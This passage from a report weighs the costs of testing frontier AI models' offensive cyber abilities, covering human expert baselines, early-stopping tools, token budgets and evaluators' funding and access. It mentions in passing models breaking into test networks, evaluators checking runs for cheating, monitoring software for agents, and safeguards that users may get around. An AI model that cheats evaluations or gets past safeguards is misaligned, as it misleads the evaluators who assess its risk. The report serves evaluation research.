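Hours are an awkward measure of hacking. Some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results, and time spent actively typing did not correlate with how well participants did. A real penetration test also usually lasts one to two weeks, so ten hours may favour whoever finds the easy weaknesses first.

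RAND ran a much larger study for AISI, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI chatbots and compared them with the other half. The participants were novices and people with some technical background, and they had up to eight hours. RAND wanted to know how much AI helps such people, so the results can't serve as an expert baseline.

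If everyone had used the full eight hours, the study would have taken 1,256 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $25 an hour, that is $31,400 before the cost of building the challenges and running the trial.

Much of that time yielded little information, because almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When nearly everyone runs out of time, an evaluator learns that a task takes these people more than eight hours, but not how much longer. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The gains in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion.

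Claude Code later solved these challenges for less than $20 in total, in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human, because the agent used newer models than the participants had and could run commands itself, while the participants had only a chatbot to advise them. RAND staff still had to step in when a process hung.

However, without the human study, readers would know from the retest only that an agent could solve some puzzles for $20, not that people with chatbots had failed at them a few months earlier. The study's results for people without AI will also stay useful longer than its results for people with AI, which go out of date with each new model.

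### What the cheaper substitutes get wrong

**First-solve times from competitions** cost the evaluator nothing. Many CTF events record when the first team solved each puzzle, and Cybench uses these times to show how hard its tasks are. Anthropic also enters Claude in live competitions, partly to compare it directly with students, professionals and other AI teams.

The first-solve time is the fastest of many attempts, so it is usually much shorter than a typical expert's time. If teams' times typically differ by a factor of two, the fastest of 10 teams will on average be about three times as fast as the median team, and the fastest of 100 nearly six times as fast. This gap grows with the number of teams, so first-solve times from different competitions are hard to compare.

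Teamwork also distorts first-solve times. Five people who solve a puzzle together in one hour may have put in five hours of work. A first-solve time can also overstate the work, because a team may spend two hours on other puzzles before it starts on this one. Peters (2025), discussing his first study in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, agreed that first-solve times could be an important reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. He had used first-solve times as the main reference point for his other CTF estimates.

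An evaluator who can get every team's solve time should use the median instead. The median still leaves out teams that never solved the puzzle, but it depends much less on the number of entrants.

Asking experts to estimate how long a task takes costs far less than timing them. At $150 an hour, three experts who each spend an hour studying a task would cost $450, compared with $10,800 for the timed baseline. The main weakness of these estimates is that someone who knows the solution can easily forget how long it takes to find.

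METR found that the staff who maintained one of its software projects fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractor's time is usually the better comparison for an attack, since most attackers start without inside knowledge. Someone who wrote a hacking task already knows where the flaw is, so they will probably underestimate how long it would take an outsider. Evaluators should therefore get estimates from experts who didn't write the task, ideally before showing them the solution.

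Timing a sample of the tasks can correct some of this error. If experts take on average 1.5 times as long as estimated on the timed tasks, the evaluator can multiply the other estimates by 1.5. AISI's timings could serve this purpose for its short and medium tasks. But a correction based on two-hour tasks may not hold for twelve-hour ones, because experts have more chances to hit dead ends in long tasks.

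AI estimates of how long tasks take people cost almost nothing, but their errors are the hardest to predict. An estimate may draw on published solutions, which describe the successful route and leave out the failed attempts. It may also reflect what is hard for models rather than what is hard for people. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A time horizon based on such estimates would partly compare models with themselves.

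If one model makes all the estimates, its errors are also likely to be similar from task to task, so adding tasks won't cancel them out. AI estimates are most defensible for sorting tasks into rough groups by length, or for short tasks where experts have checked a sample.

### Tasks that take days or weeks

The price of a baseline grows at least in proportion to the length of the task:

| Task length | Pay for six full-length attempts at $150 an hour |
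|---|---|
| 12 hours | $10,800 |
| 20 hours | $18,000 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | $36,000 |
| 160 hours (about a month) | $144,000 |

The true increase is probably steeper, because fewer people finish long tasks. If the success rate fell from half to a quarter, the evaluator would need twice as many attempts, which would double all these figures.

Whether that is too much depends on what the task cost to make. AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate. The range has about 20 machines on four subnets, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Timing experts on it would cost about $18,000, or 7% of the $250,000 assumed for building Zero Energy. For a task that a model wrote for 64 cents, timing experts would be nearly the whole cost.

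An evaluator can lower the cost of timing experts on a long task by dividing it into stretches. Suppose a 40-hour attack has five 8-hour stretches and an expert has an 80% chance of completing each. Only about a third of experts would finish the whole attack, so three successes would take about nine attempts and cost roughly $55,000. If different experts start each stretch from a saved copy of the network, a failure wastes 8 hours instead of up to 40, and three successes on every stretch would cost about $22,500. Adding up the stretch times will probably underestimate the time needed for the whole attack, because no expert loses time to a mistake made in an earlier stretch.

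Very long baselines have problems that money doesn't solve. Few specialists can take a month away from their jobs. Professionals also increasingly use AI tools in their ordinary work, so evaluators will find it harder to get unaided times and to check that people worked unaided. And a firm would normally give a month-long attack to a team, so one person's time is an artificial comparison.

Evaluators don't need a human baseline to find out whether a model can break into a particular network, and AISI didn't use one for Zero Energy. Human times are more useful for tracking trends and explaining them to people outside the field. Peters argues that a policymaker can immediately understand that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take human experts six minutes, whereas a benchmark score is much harder to understand.

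Timing experts on a sample of tasks is worth the money as a way to check whether the estimates for long tasks are generally too low. With $50,000, an evaluator could buy 333 expert hours at $150 an hour. That would pay for six attempts at one 55-hour task, or two attempts at each of 16 ten-hour tasks. If half the attempts succeed, the second option should produce at least one completion time for each of about 12 tasks. Each time would be rough, but together they would be enough to check the estimates in general, which one precise time cannot do.

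## Trials of staged testing and early stopping

Evaluators learn more for their money by timing many tasks roughly than by timing one precisely. They can apply the same principle to model runs by saving expensive tests for models that might pass them, no longer repeating a task once the score is clear, or dropping tasks that reveal little. These methods work well on static question sets, but there is much less evidence that they work on long cyber runs.

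### Cheap tests first

In staged testing, every model first takes a cheap test, such as a question set or some short CTFs with a low token cap. Models that reach a pass mark go on to longer CTFs with a higher cap. Those that do well there go on to a cyber range, where each run uses 100 million tokens or more.

The clearest published example of staged testing is Flash-HELM, which reduces the compute needed to run Stanford's HELM, a static benchmark. According to Hugging Face, the evaluator runs low-compute tests on all the models, then uses more compute only on the top candidates.

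AISI has the tests for a similar system in cybersecurity: question sets, CTFs at 2.5 million tokens and ranges at up to 100 million. But it hasn't published a pass mark for moving from one to the next. In the data McFadyen and colleagues used, ten models attempted the CTFs and five attempted The Last Ones. The five included Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out five months later, so they weren't simply the strongest. AISI may have wanted models from different periods.

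The invented example below shows how much staging can save. An evaluator has 20 models. Eight pass the short CTFs, and three of those pass the longer ones. A range run costs $900, which is close to the earlier estimates for Zero Energy with hosting and a person on watch included.

| Test | Cost per model | All 20 models take it | With staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short CTFs, 5 runs each at $1 | $250 | $5,000 | $5,000 (20 models) |
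| 50 longer CTFs, 10 runs each at $10 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 (8 models) |
| One range, 10 runs at $900 | $9,000 | $180,000 | $27,000 (3 models) |
| Total | $14,250 | $285,000 | $72,000 |

Staging saves about three quarters of the cost if the evaluator already has the short CTFs. Writing 50 of them at AISI's lowest bounty payment would cost about $195,000, nearly as much as the $213,000 saved. A public set would be free. Models may have seen the answers, but that would mostly send too many models on to the next test, which wastes money but doesn't cause the evaluator to miss a capable model.

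The saving also depends on having weak models to reject. The newest frontier models solve nearly all the CTFs that AISI uses, so an institute that tests only those models would save nothing by running the CTFs first. Staging is more useful for screening the many smaller and open-weight models.

### When the cheap test misses a capable model

Suppose four of the 20 models could complete the range, and a capable model passes each of the two sets of CTFs 90% of the time. If the two results are independent, a capable model has an 81% chance of reaching the range. The chance that all four get there is only 43% (0.81⁴), so the evaluator will probably miss at least one. More repeats or a lower pass mark would reduce this kind of error.

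Repeating a cheap test doesn't help if the test is biased against the model. AISI's hypothetical model, which needs 50 million tokens to reach a 30% success rate, would almost always miss a 15% pass mark at 2 million tokens, however many runs the evaluator paid for.

*ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of agents on scientific software, shows that early results can mislead. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished ahead, so an evaluator who kept only the leader at ten minutes would have dropped Fable. These figures come from hour-long runs, and agents told they had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

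Refusals can have the same effect. When Kassianik and colleagues first ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, the model refused so often that it would have missed almost any sensible pass mark. It did well after OpenAI verified their account. Reading some of a model's transcripts before ruling it out is therefore worthwhile.

The pass mark should usually be low, because passing a weak model costs much less than missing a capable one. In the example, sending a weak model to the range wastes $9,000. If missing a capable model would do $1 million of harm, the range runs are worth buying for any model with more than a 0.9% chance of being capable, assuming the runs would reveal that capability.

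### How optstop decides when to stop

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer repeat trials, where a trial is one attempt at one item, such as a question or a CTF. They usually fix the number of trials in advance, so they keep paying for more after some scores are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that works with AISI's Inspect testing software and checks during the evaluation whether more trials are worth running.

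The tool estimates how often the model succeeds at each item and stops repeating the item once that estimate is precise enough. It also estimates the model's average score across a group of items and skips the group's remaining trials once that average is precise enough.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gives the statistical model for pass/fail scores:

```
θ_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ + σ × z_i)))
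s_i ~ Binomial(n_i, θ_i)
```

Here θ_i is the model's true success rate on item *i*, and s_i is the number of successes in n_i trials. The group's typical level is μ, the spread between items is σ, and z_i is how far item *i* differs from the typical item. Because all items share μ and σ, results on one item also inform the estimates for the others, which helps when some items have had only a few trials.

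The calculation starts from a weak assumption about the success rate and updates it as results come in. After each batch of trials, optstop works out a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true average with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. It stops when either of two conditions holds:

- The interval is narrower than a target. With a target of 5 percentage points, the estimate is precise to about 2.5 points either way.
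- The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to the recent widths and checks whether its slope is close to zero.

If neither happens, the evaluator runs all the planned trials. The evaluator also has to put the items in random order, because otherwise the tool might stop after a series of easy ones and report a score that is too high.

### What optstop saved

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score (pass/fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, middle and high performance. Almost every setting had 200 items, each run ten times, for a total of 2,000 trials. He ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the full and shortened scores came from the same data.

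The tool would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials. The shortened score differed from the full one by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and by 2.2 points at most. The tool would have removed the largest share of trials from tests with continuous scores, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. For pass/fail tests, which include most CTFs, it would have removed 59% to 84%.

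The pooled results showed that stopping early made no practical difference, but three of the nine settings had too little data to show this on their own. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In simulations of pass/fail tests where items varied moderately in difficulty, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

Early stopping needs more caution when a model rarely succeeds, because a run of early failures can look like a precise score of zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch tested this safeguard on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, compared with 910 trials and an estimate of 0.8% with it.

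The default threshold of 1% may be too low for cyber work. Irregular's two examples of expensive but practical attacks had success rates of 1.7% and 4.16%, so the safeguard would switch off once the estimate approached the true rate. An evaluator can raise the threshold, and Pilditch used 10% for the synthetic test.

The nine settings covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. None involved agents or long cyber runs. Other evidence for early stopping also comes from static tests. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, cut computing costs by 80% on a leaderboard for models that process images and text. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to choose questions for a new one.

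A typical CTF exercise also has fewer trials to cut. In the pass/fail tests, optstop would have stopped after roughly 320 to 820 trials. AISI's 71 CTFs, run ten times each, come to 710 trials per model. At the same precision, optstop might halve the cost of testing a model that solves almost everything or almost nothing, but save little on a model in between. With five runs per task, or 355 trials, it would rarely save much. Ten runs on a single range are far too few to reach that precision, so evaluators would probably still run all ten.

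If an evaluator only wants to know whether a model can complete a range, a simpler rule is to stop at the first success. With a limit of ten runs, this takes about 3.2 runs on average for a model that succeeds 30% of the time. A model that always fails still uses all ten, and those runs are often the most expensive because they continue until the token cap. Stopping at the first success also leaves the evaluator without a good estimate of the success rate or the cost per success.

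### Why long runs compress badly

Running fewer tasks also cuts costs, but by much more for static tests than for agent tests. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the compute for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another project reduced a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the reported reduction is only by a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

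The agent figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help to rank them. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the task's pass rate, and is highest when *p* is 50%.

This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. The rankings stayed close to those from the full tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

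That is a serious limitation for cyber evaluators, who often need to know whether a model can do something dangerous rather than how it ranks against other models. The filter also removes the hardest tasks, which matter most for judging dangerous capability. The paper advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a large jump in ability. None of its benchmarks was a cyber test.

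Agent tests are hard to shrink partly because they contain few tasks to begin with. An evaluator can drop 13,900 questions from a set of 14,000 and still have 100, but dropping the same share of 71 CTFs would leave fewer than one. A range is a single task, so it can't be shortened by dropping tasks.

An agent's result on one task is also a poor predictor of its results on the others. Across the study's eight agent benchmarks, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Chance also affects each long run, because an early wrong turn can ruin hours of work. With fewer tasks, an evaluator may need to repeat each one more times, which reduces the saving.

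Removing half the tasks may not halve the cost, because some tasks cost more to run than others. If a suite has 60 short tasks at $1 a run and ten long ones at $50 a run, dropping 40 of the short tasks cuts the number of tasks by 57% but the cost by only 7%.

### The search for a minimum informative budget

Run length therefore accounts for most of the cost, and AISI is trying to find out how short runs can safely be. It proposes a minimum informative budget, the budget beyond which a model's reach stops growing. Reach is the share of tasks the model can solve at all, and McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs.

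It is hard to tell when a model has stopped improving with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or only about 0.3 points over the last doubling before the cap. With 71 CTFs and five runs each, one extra success in the 355 runs adds 0.28 points, so two late successes are enough for a model to count as still improving. Some of the ten models that passed the threshold could have done so with no more than that.

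An evaluator also needs to check how high a curve is, because a flat curve can mean either a weak model or a strong one. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the oldest and the newest had levelled off. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

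### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

If evaluators could predict results at 100 million tokens from runs at 5 million, they could avoid most long runs. AISI says it is developing methods for this, but its blog listed no later post about them by 25 November 2026.

The obvious way to forecast success at a larger budget is to extend the roughly straight line between success rate and the logarithm of the budget. Suppose a model solves 10% of runs within 2.5 million tokens and 16% within 5 million, a gain of 6 points per doubling. Reaching 100 million takes another 4.3 doublings, so the forecast is about 42%. With 355 runs, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 29% to 55%. The range is wide because any error in the slope adds to the forecast's error with each doubling. Differences between tasks would widen it further.

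The trend may also change as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* measured agents on four benchmarks outside cybersecurity at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then declined, so a forecast from the steepest part of the curve would be too high. A forecast can also be too low, because a task may become solvable within a narrow range of budgets, and runs that end below that range give little indication of performance above it.

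*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes a related method that predicts the most steps or tokens an agent should need to succeed at each new task, and updates its predictions as tasks finish. The method keeps average spending per task within a budget by cutting some runs short. A prediction can't be checked if the run ends before the predicted limit, so some runs have to continue past the point where stopping would be cheapest.

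For now, cheap runs are more useful for choosing which long runs to pay for than for replacing them. A model that is still improving quickly at 5 million tokens is a good candidate for a larger budget. One that has levelled off near zero may still deserve a few long runs if missing a capability would have serious consequences.

### Costs that remain

Fewer runs leave fewer transcripts to read, but someone still has to check surprising successes for cheating, and one false success matters more when there are few runs. Staff still have to secure the test environment and be available when something goes wrong.

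None of these methods reduces the cost of writing tasks, building ranges or timing human experts. Even if the evaluator of Zero Energy could have removed 97% of the two Astra models' successful runs, it would have saved about $6,500 on inference and none of the assumed $250,000 for construction.

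## Budgets compared: developers, governments, companies, nonprofits and universities

Whether an evaluator can afford hands-on cyber testing depends mostly on which test it wants to run. Three hypothetical cost estimates, calculated from published prices and assumed wages, show how much the totals and the main expenses differ.

### Three bills

The small CTF study matches StealthBench in size, with 771 runs by eight models on 14 small web applications, and in its $345 bill for model use and judging. A researcher paid $50 an hour spends 160 hours preparing the tasks and fixing problems, and also reads a tenth of the transcripts, spending ten minutes on each. Each run needs half an hour of container time at 50 cents an hour.

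The full CTF suite uses 78 existing tasks, the number of its own CTFs that AISI analysed in July 2026. Nine models each attempt every task ten times, for a total of 7,020 runs, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Each run costs $10, the average AISI reported for that cap, and takes four hours on average. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, 50 million tokens would last about 10.5 hours, but many runs stop early. A panel of models reads every transcript at 8 cents each, people read one in ten, and an engineer spends 320 hours keeping everything working.

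The programme adds a new range and human baselines to that suite. Four people build the range in five months, at $150,000 a year each. The three strongest models then attempt it 12 times each. Each attempt costs the average of the two Astra models' median costs on Zero Energy, and one person watches each set of four attempts. A specialist then spends a day on each range transcript. For the human baselines, experts make six 40-hour attempts at the range and six attempts at each of the suite's six longest tasks. At $150 an hour, their pay is $90,000, and recruiting and checking add $20,000.

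| | Small CTF study | Full CTF suite | Programme with a new range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use, including automated transcript reading | $345 | $70,800 | $81,500 |
| Machines | $190 | $14,000 | $24,500 |
| People reading transcripts and watching runs | $640 | $5,900 | $33,300 |
| Set-up and upkeep | $8,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Timing experts | – | – | $110,000 |
| Building the range | – | – | $250,000 |
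| Total | $9,200 | $107,000 | $515,000 |

In the small study, the researcher's preparation time accounts for 87% of the cost and model use for about 4%, so doubling every token price would raise the total by only about 4%.

Model use makes up 66% of the cost of the full suite, but only because someone has already paid for the tasks. Writing 78 new tasks at AISI's lowest bounty payment would add about $304,000, bringing the total to $411,000. At the highest payment, the new tasks would add $1.5 million.

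In the programme, building the range accounts for 49% of the cost, timing experts for 21% and model use for 16%.

Wages are the least certain part of the programme's cost. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that a technical employee of the US government's CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, building the range would cost $583,000 and the programme would cost $849,000.

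The assumed $150 an hour for experts is within the UK range of $125 to $190 that Bowley gives in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, but a security firm may charge much more. In Lyptus Research's funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Sean Peters says two professional red-teamers (people who attack a client's systems to test them) cost about $30,000 a week. If each works 40 hours, that is $375 an hour per person, and the programme's spending on experts would rise from $90,000 to $225,000.

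Token costs could also be higher. AISI found that the latest models' scores improved further with token budgets above 100 million. If larger token budgets doubled the average cost of a CTF run to $20, the full suite would cost $177,000.

### Whole budgets and cyber budgets

AISI could pay for the programme many times over. It receives £66 million a year (about $86 million) and has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. The budget figure dates from when AISI had an interim director, so the current budget may differ. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which helps it test open-weight models. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so AISI depends on the developers to test those.

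CAISI has a much smaller budget. IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. If CAISI spent all of it on technical staff at $350,000 each, it could pay for about 43 people.

The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. A House committee has approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also told Obernolte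 that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal service and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The larger sum includes roughly $5.7 million for computing, which IFP sets at 8% of staff and overhead costs. IFP also expects finished tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would free their builders for other work. That looks too optimistic for cyber ranges after Zero Energy, so $84 million may be too low.

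Among nonprofits, METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It has since hired more people, so it probably spends more now. Lyptus Research had received only $73,000, in two grants, by spring 2026, when it published its study of cyber time horizons and ran out of money.

Peters then drew up two six-month budgets. The smaller one allocates $200,000 to cyber and related work, with $100,000 for salaries and $50,000 each for model use and human experts. The larger one allocates $460,000, with $160,000 for salaries and $150,000 each for model use and experts. Most of the additional money would go to model use and experts, which Lyptus had bought sparingly for its first study. Even $150,000 would cover the model use for only about two runs of the full suite.

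University groups usually depend on grants for particular projects. AISI's Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 (about $260,000) per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. If two thirds of a maximum grant goes to salaries, the remaining $87,000 or so would just cover model use and machines for one run of the full suite.

The table gives each bill as a share of the organisation's whole budget or grant.

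| Evaluator | Money available | Small CTF study | Full CTF suite | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | about $86 million a year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| CAISI | about $15 million in 2026 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| University project | up to $260,000 per grant | 3.5% | 41% | 198% |
| Lyptus Research | $73,000 in its first two grants | 13% | 146% | 706% |

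These shares make the cyber teams at the larger organisations look better funded than they are. AISI's budget also pays for research on safeguards, alignment, human influence and other subjects. CAISI also has to write standards and test for biological and chemical risks, and METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of their models.

If AISI, CAISI and METR each spent a tenth of their money on cyber tests (an invented share), AISI would have $8.6 million for them, CAISI $1.5 million and METR about $820,000. A single programme would use 6% of AISI's sum, 34% of CAISI's and 63% of METR's.

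A single programme of evaluations will go out of date as new models arrive. Running the full suite four times a year and building two ranges, each with new baselines, would cost about $1.2 million a year. AISI could easily afford that. It would use most of CAISI's assumed cyber budget, and with IFP's estimate of staff costs, the total would be $1.9 million, which exceeds that budget. METR could afford the yearly programme only by cutting something else.

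Computing grants can help with only part of this. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 computing grant in July 2026 to a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs its own benchmarks. That sum would cover model use for the full suite more than eight times, but an evaluator with no security specialists would still have nobody to build a cyber range.

Developers can afford all three bills. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, less than one day of that researcher's use, and model use for the full suite costs about as much as 30 days of it. OpenAI's figure covers research in general, not cyber testing specifically, and list prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models. But a company that spends this much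 on ordinary research is unlikely to skip a cyber test because of the token bill.

A commercial evaluator's budget depends on what clients will pay. Irregular can spread the cost of writing its private tasks by reusing them on each new model, but it has to replace tasks that models have mastered. It found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time on its small network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% of the time on its challenges about finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Irregular can no longer use those two groups to tell whether the next model is better, but it can still use its challenges about avoiding detection, on which GPT-6 Astra scored only 52%.

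The EU's AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside. METR has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, not on hacking. The contract provides a small part of METR's income.

### Does cost keep outsiders from checking?

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, argues in a Hugging Face article that money now limits universities, government AI safety institutes and journalists more than technical ability does when they try to test frontier agents. Agent tests are expensive, repeating them multiplies the cost, and universities don't set aside money for this kind of computing. The coalition argues that if only developers can afford reliable results, testing will become concentrated among them unless someone else pays for outsiders to do it.

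One of its examples is PaperBench, which tests how well agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. Testing one agent costs about $9,500, and comparing six models with three repeats costs more than $150,000. Because many groups couldn't afford the original, OpenAI created a cheaper version that measures less and doesn't run the agent's code.

In July, AISI warned that the most informative evaluations might be expensive. A month earlier, AISI and Irregular had sounded less worried. They wrote that individual runs would not become unmanageably expensive, and that the cost comes from needing many tasks and repeats.

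The two positions are compatible for the full suite. Almost any evaluator can pay $10 for a run, but many can't afford the $107,000 study. The study is expensive because of its scale, since halving the repeats would save about $35,000 in model use. EvalEval is right that the full price excludes journalists and most university projects.

The small study doesn't fit EvalEval's argument well, because a university group can pay $9,200, most of it for the time of a researcher it may already employ. If a developer claims that its model can't carry out a certain attack, a cheap study may find the one genuine success needed to refute the claim. But a cheap study that finds none doesn't confirm the claim, because the model might have succeeded with more tokens or attempts. Cost is therefore a bigger obstacle for outsiders trying to confirm that a model is safe than for those trying to show that it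 is dangerous.

Building the range and timing the experts cost the programme $360,000, while model use for the 36 range runs cost less than $11,000. Fewer repeats would save little, and even if tokens were free, the programme would still pay more than four fifths of its bill.

EvalEval's claim about government institutes also needs qualifying, because the programme would cost AISI less than 1% of its budget. The claim fits CAISI better, particularly if CAISI had to replace a range every few months.

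Public funders may be slow to fill the gap. A white paper by the Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes research on AI and cybersecurity as "nobody's budget line". It adds that existing funding schemes weren't designed for a field that needs both long-term capacity and answers within months. If a university spends six months applying for a grant, models may already be able to solve the tasks it proposed to test them on by the time the money arrives.

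### Access to the right model

A university with $1 million could pay for the whole programme and still be unable to repeat AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI needed OpenAI's agreement to test the model before release and with its cyber safeguards switched off.

Safeguards matter because scores don't distinguish refusals from failures, a problem Kassianik and colleagues had when they first tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals through its Daybreak access scheme, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI still monitors how they use it. Evaluators outside the scheme can test only the public version, which OpenAI launched with tighter safeguards than the version AISI received. Testing the public version shows what an ordinary user could do with the model, but not what someone who got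 around the safeguards could do.

Government agencies can also lack access. IFP reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other vital systems, still didn't have access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

METR has had unusually deep access to AI companies on a much smaller budget than AISI's. For a risk report in 2026, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received confidential information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, so it didn't get this access as a paid supplier. But the companies can withhold access next time, and other nonprofits can't count on getting it.

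Evaluators who have no agreement with a developer can download open-weight models. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. If frontier time horizons double every 4.7 months, the frontier horizon is roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of a model that far behind. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about hacking tools that will soon be widely available, but less about the newest closed models.

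### Four days with a new model

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after customers began using the model.

In four days, an evaluator with a single copy of Zero Energy could complete six runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, half as many as AISI completed, or two at GPT-6 Astra's slower pace. The number of runs matters when a model succeeds only some of the time. If the true success rate were 30%, six runs would all fail about 12% of the time, compared with about 1% for 12 runs.

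Using more machines can shorten the running time fairly cheaply. Running the full suite on one model takes 780 attempts, or about 3,120 hours at four hours each. With 33 containers running in parallel, it could finish in four days if the developer's servers accepted that many sessions at once.

People are harder to add at short notice. Twelve range transcripts, at a day each, would occupy four specialists for three days, and they couldn't start on a transcript until its run had finished. If they found a mistake in the set-up on the last day, they would have no time to repeat the test. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to start some attempts at the next version from outside the network and others from inside it. This should remove the ambiguity that the router error caused, but it will double the number of runs if AISI keeps the same number of repeats for each starting point.

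No one can build a range or recruit experts in four days, so an evaluator has to pay for both before it knows which models it will get to test. AISI and the developers can do this because they expect a steady supply of new models. A university that spent $360,000 on a range and baselines might never receive a pre-release model to test with them.

A short test is also more reliable when a model succeeds than when it fails. Within the four days, GPT-6.2 Astra clearly showed that it could break into the network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore ask for longer access than one who expects to find it.

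### Hiring specialists

A cyber range that takes four people five months requires 20 person-months of work. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can spare four people for this. Lyptus planned a team of three, so the same work would occupy all of them for nearly seven months. Peters also writes that building cyber benchmarks takes deeper hacking expertise than Lyptus has, which is one reason he prefers studies that compare models with human professionals.

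Governments often can't match what these specialists earn elsewhere. IFP bases its estimate for CAISI on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It says senior researchers will need more, which CAISI can pay only under special hiring rules. The firm that charges $30,000 a week for two red-teamers would bring in about $780,000 a year per person if they had paid work every week. That includes overheads and profit, but it is more than twice the full cost of a CAISI employee. Roll Call reports that CAISI also faces a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment too.

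METR has a similar difficulty. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has to compete with frontier AI companies for the people it needs. Universities train many of these people but keep a smaller share of them than they used to. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to figures that Hugging Face cites.

Lyptus says that Australia has the talent but too few organisations to employ it, so a funder might get more testing for its money there than in London or San Francisco. Funding work abroad works less well for tests that rely on classified information. IFP wants CAISI to use such information and work with intelligence agencies, which requires staff with security clearance. A foreign nonprofit can't simply hire cleared staff, and they couldn't share classified information with it anyway.

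### Who can run which test now

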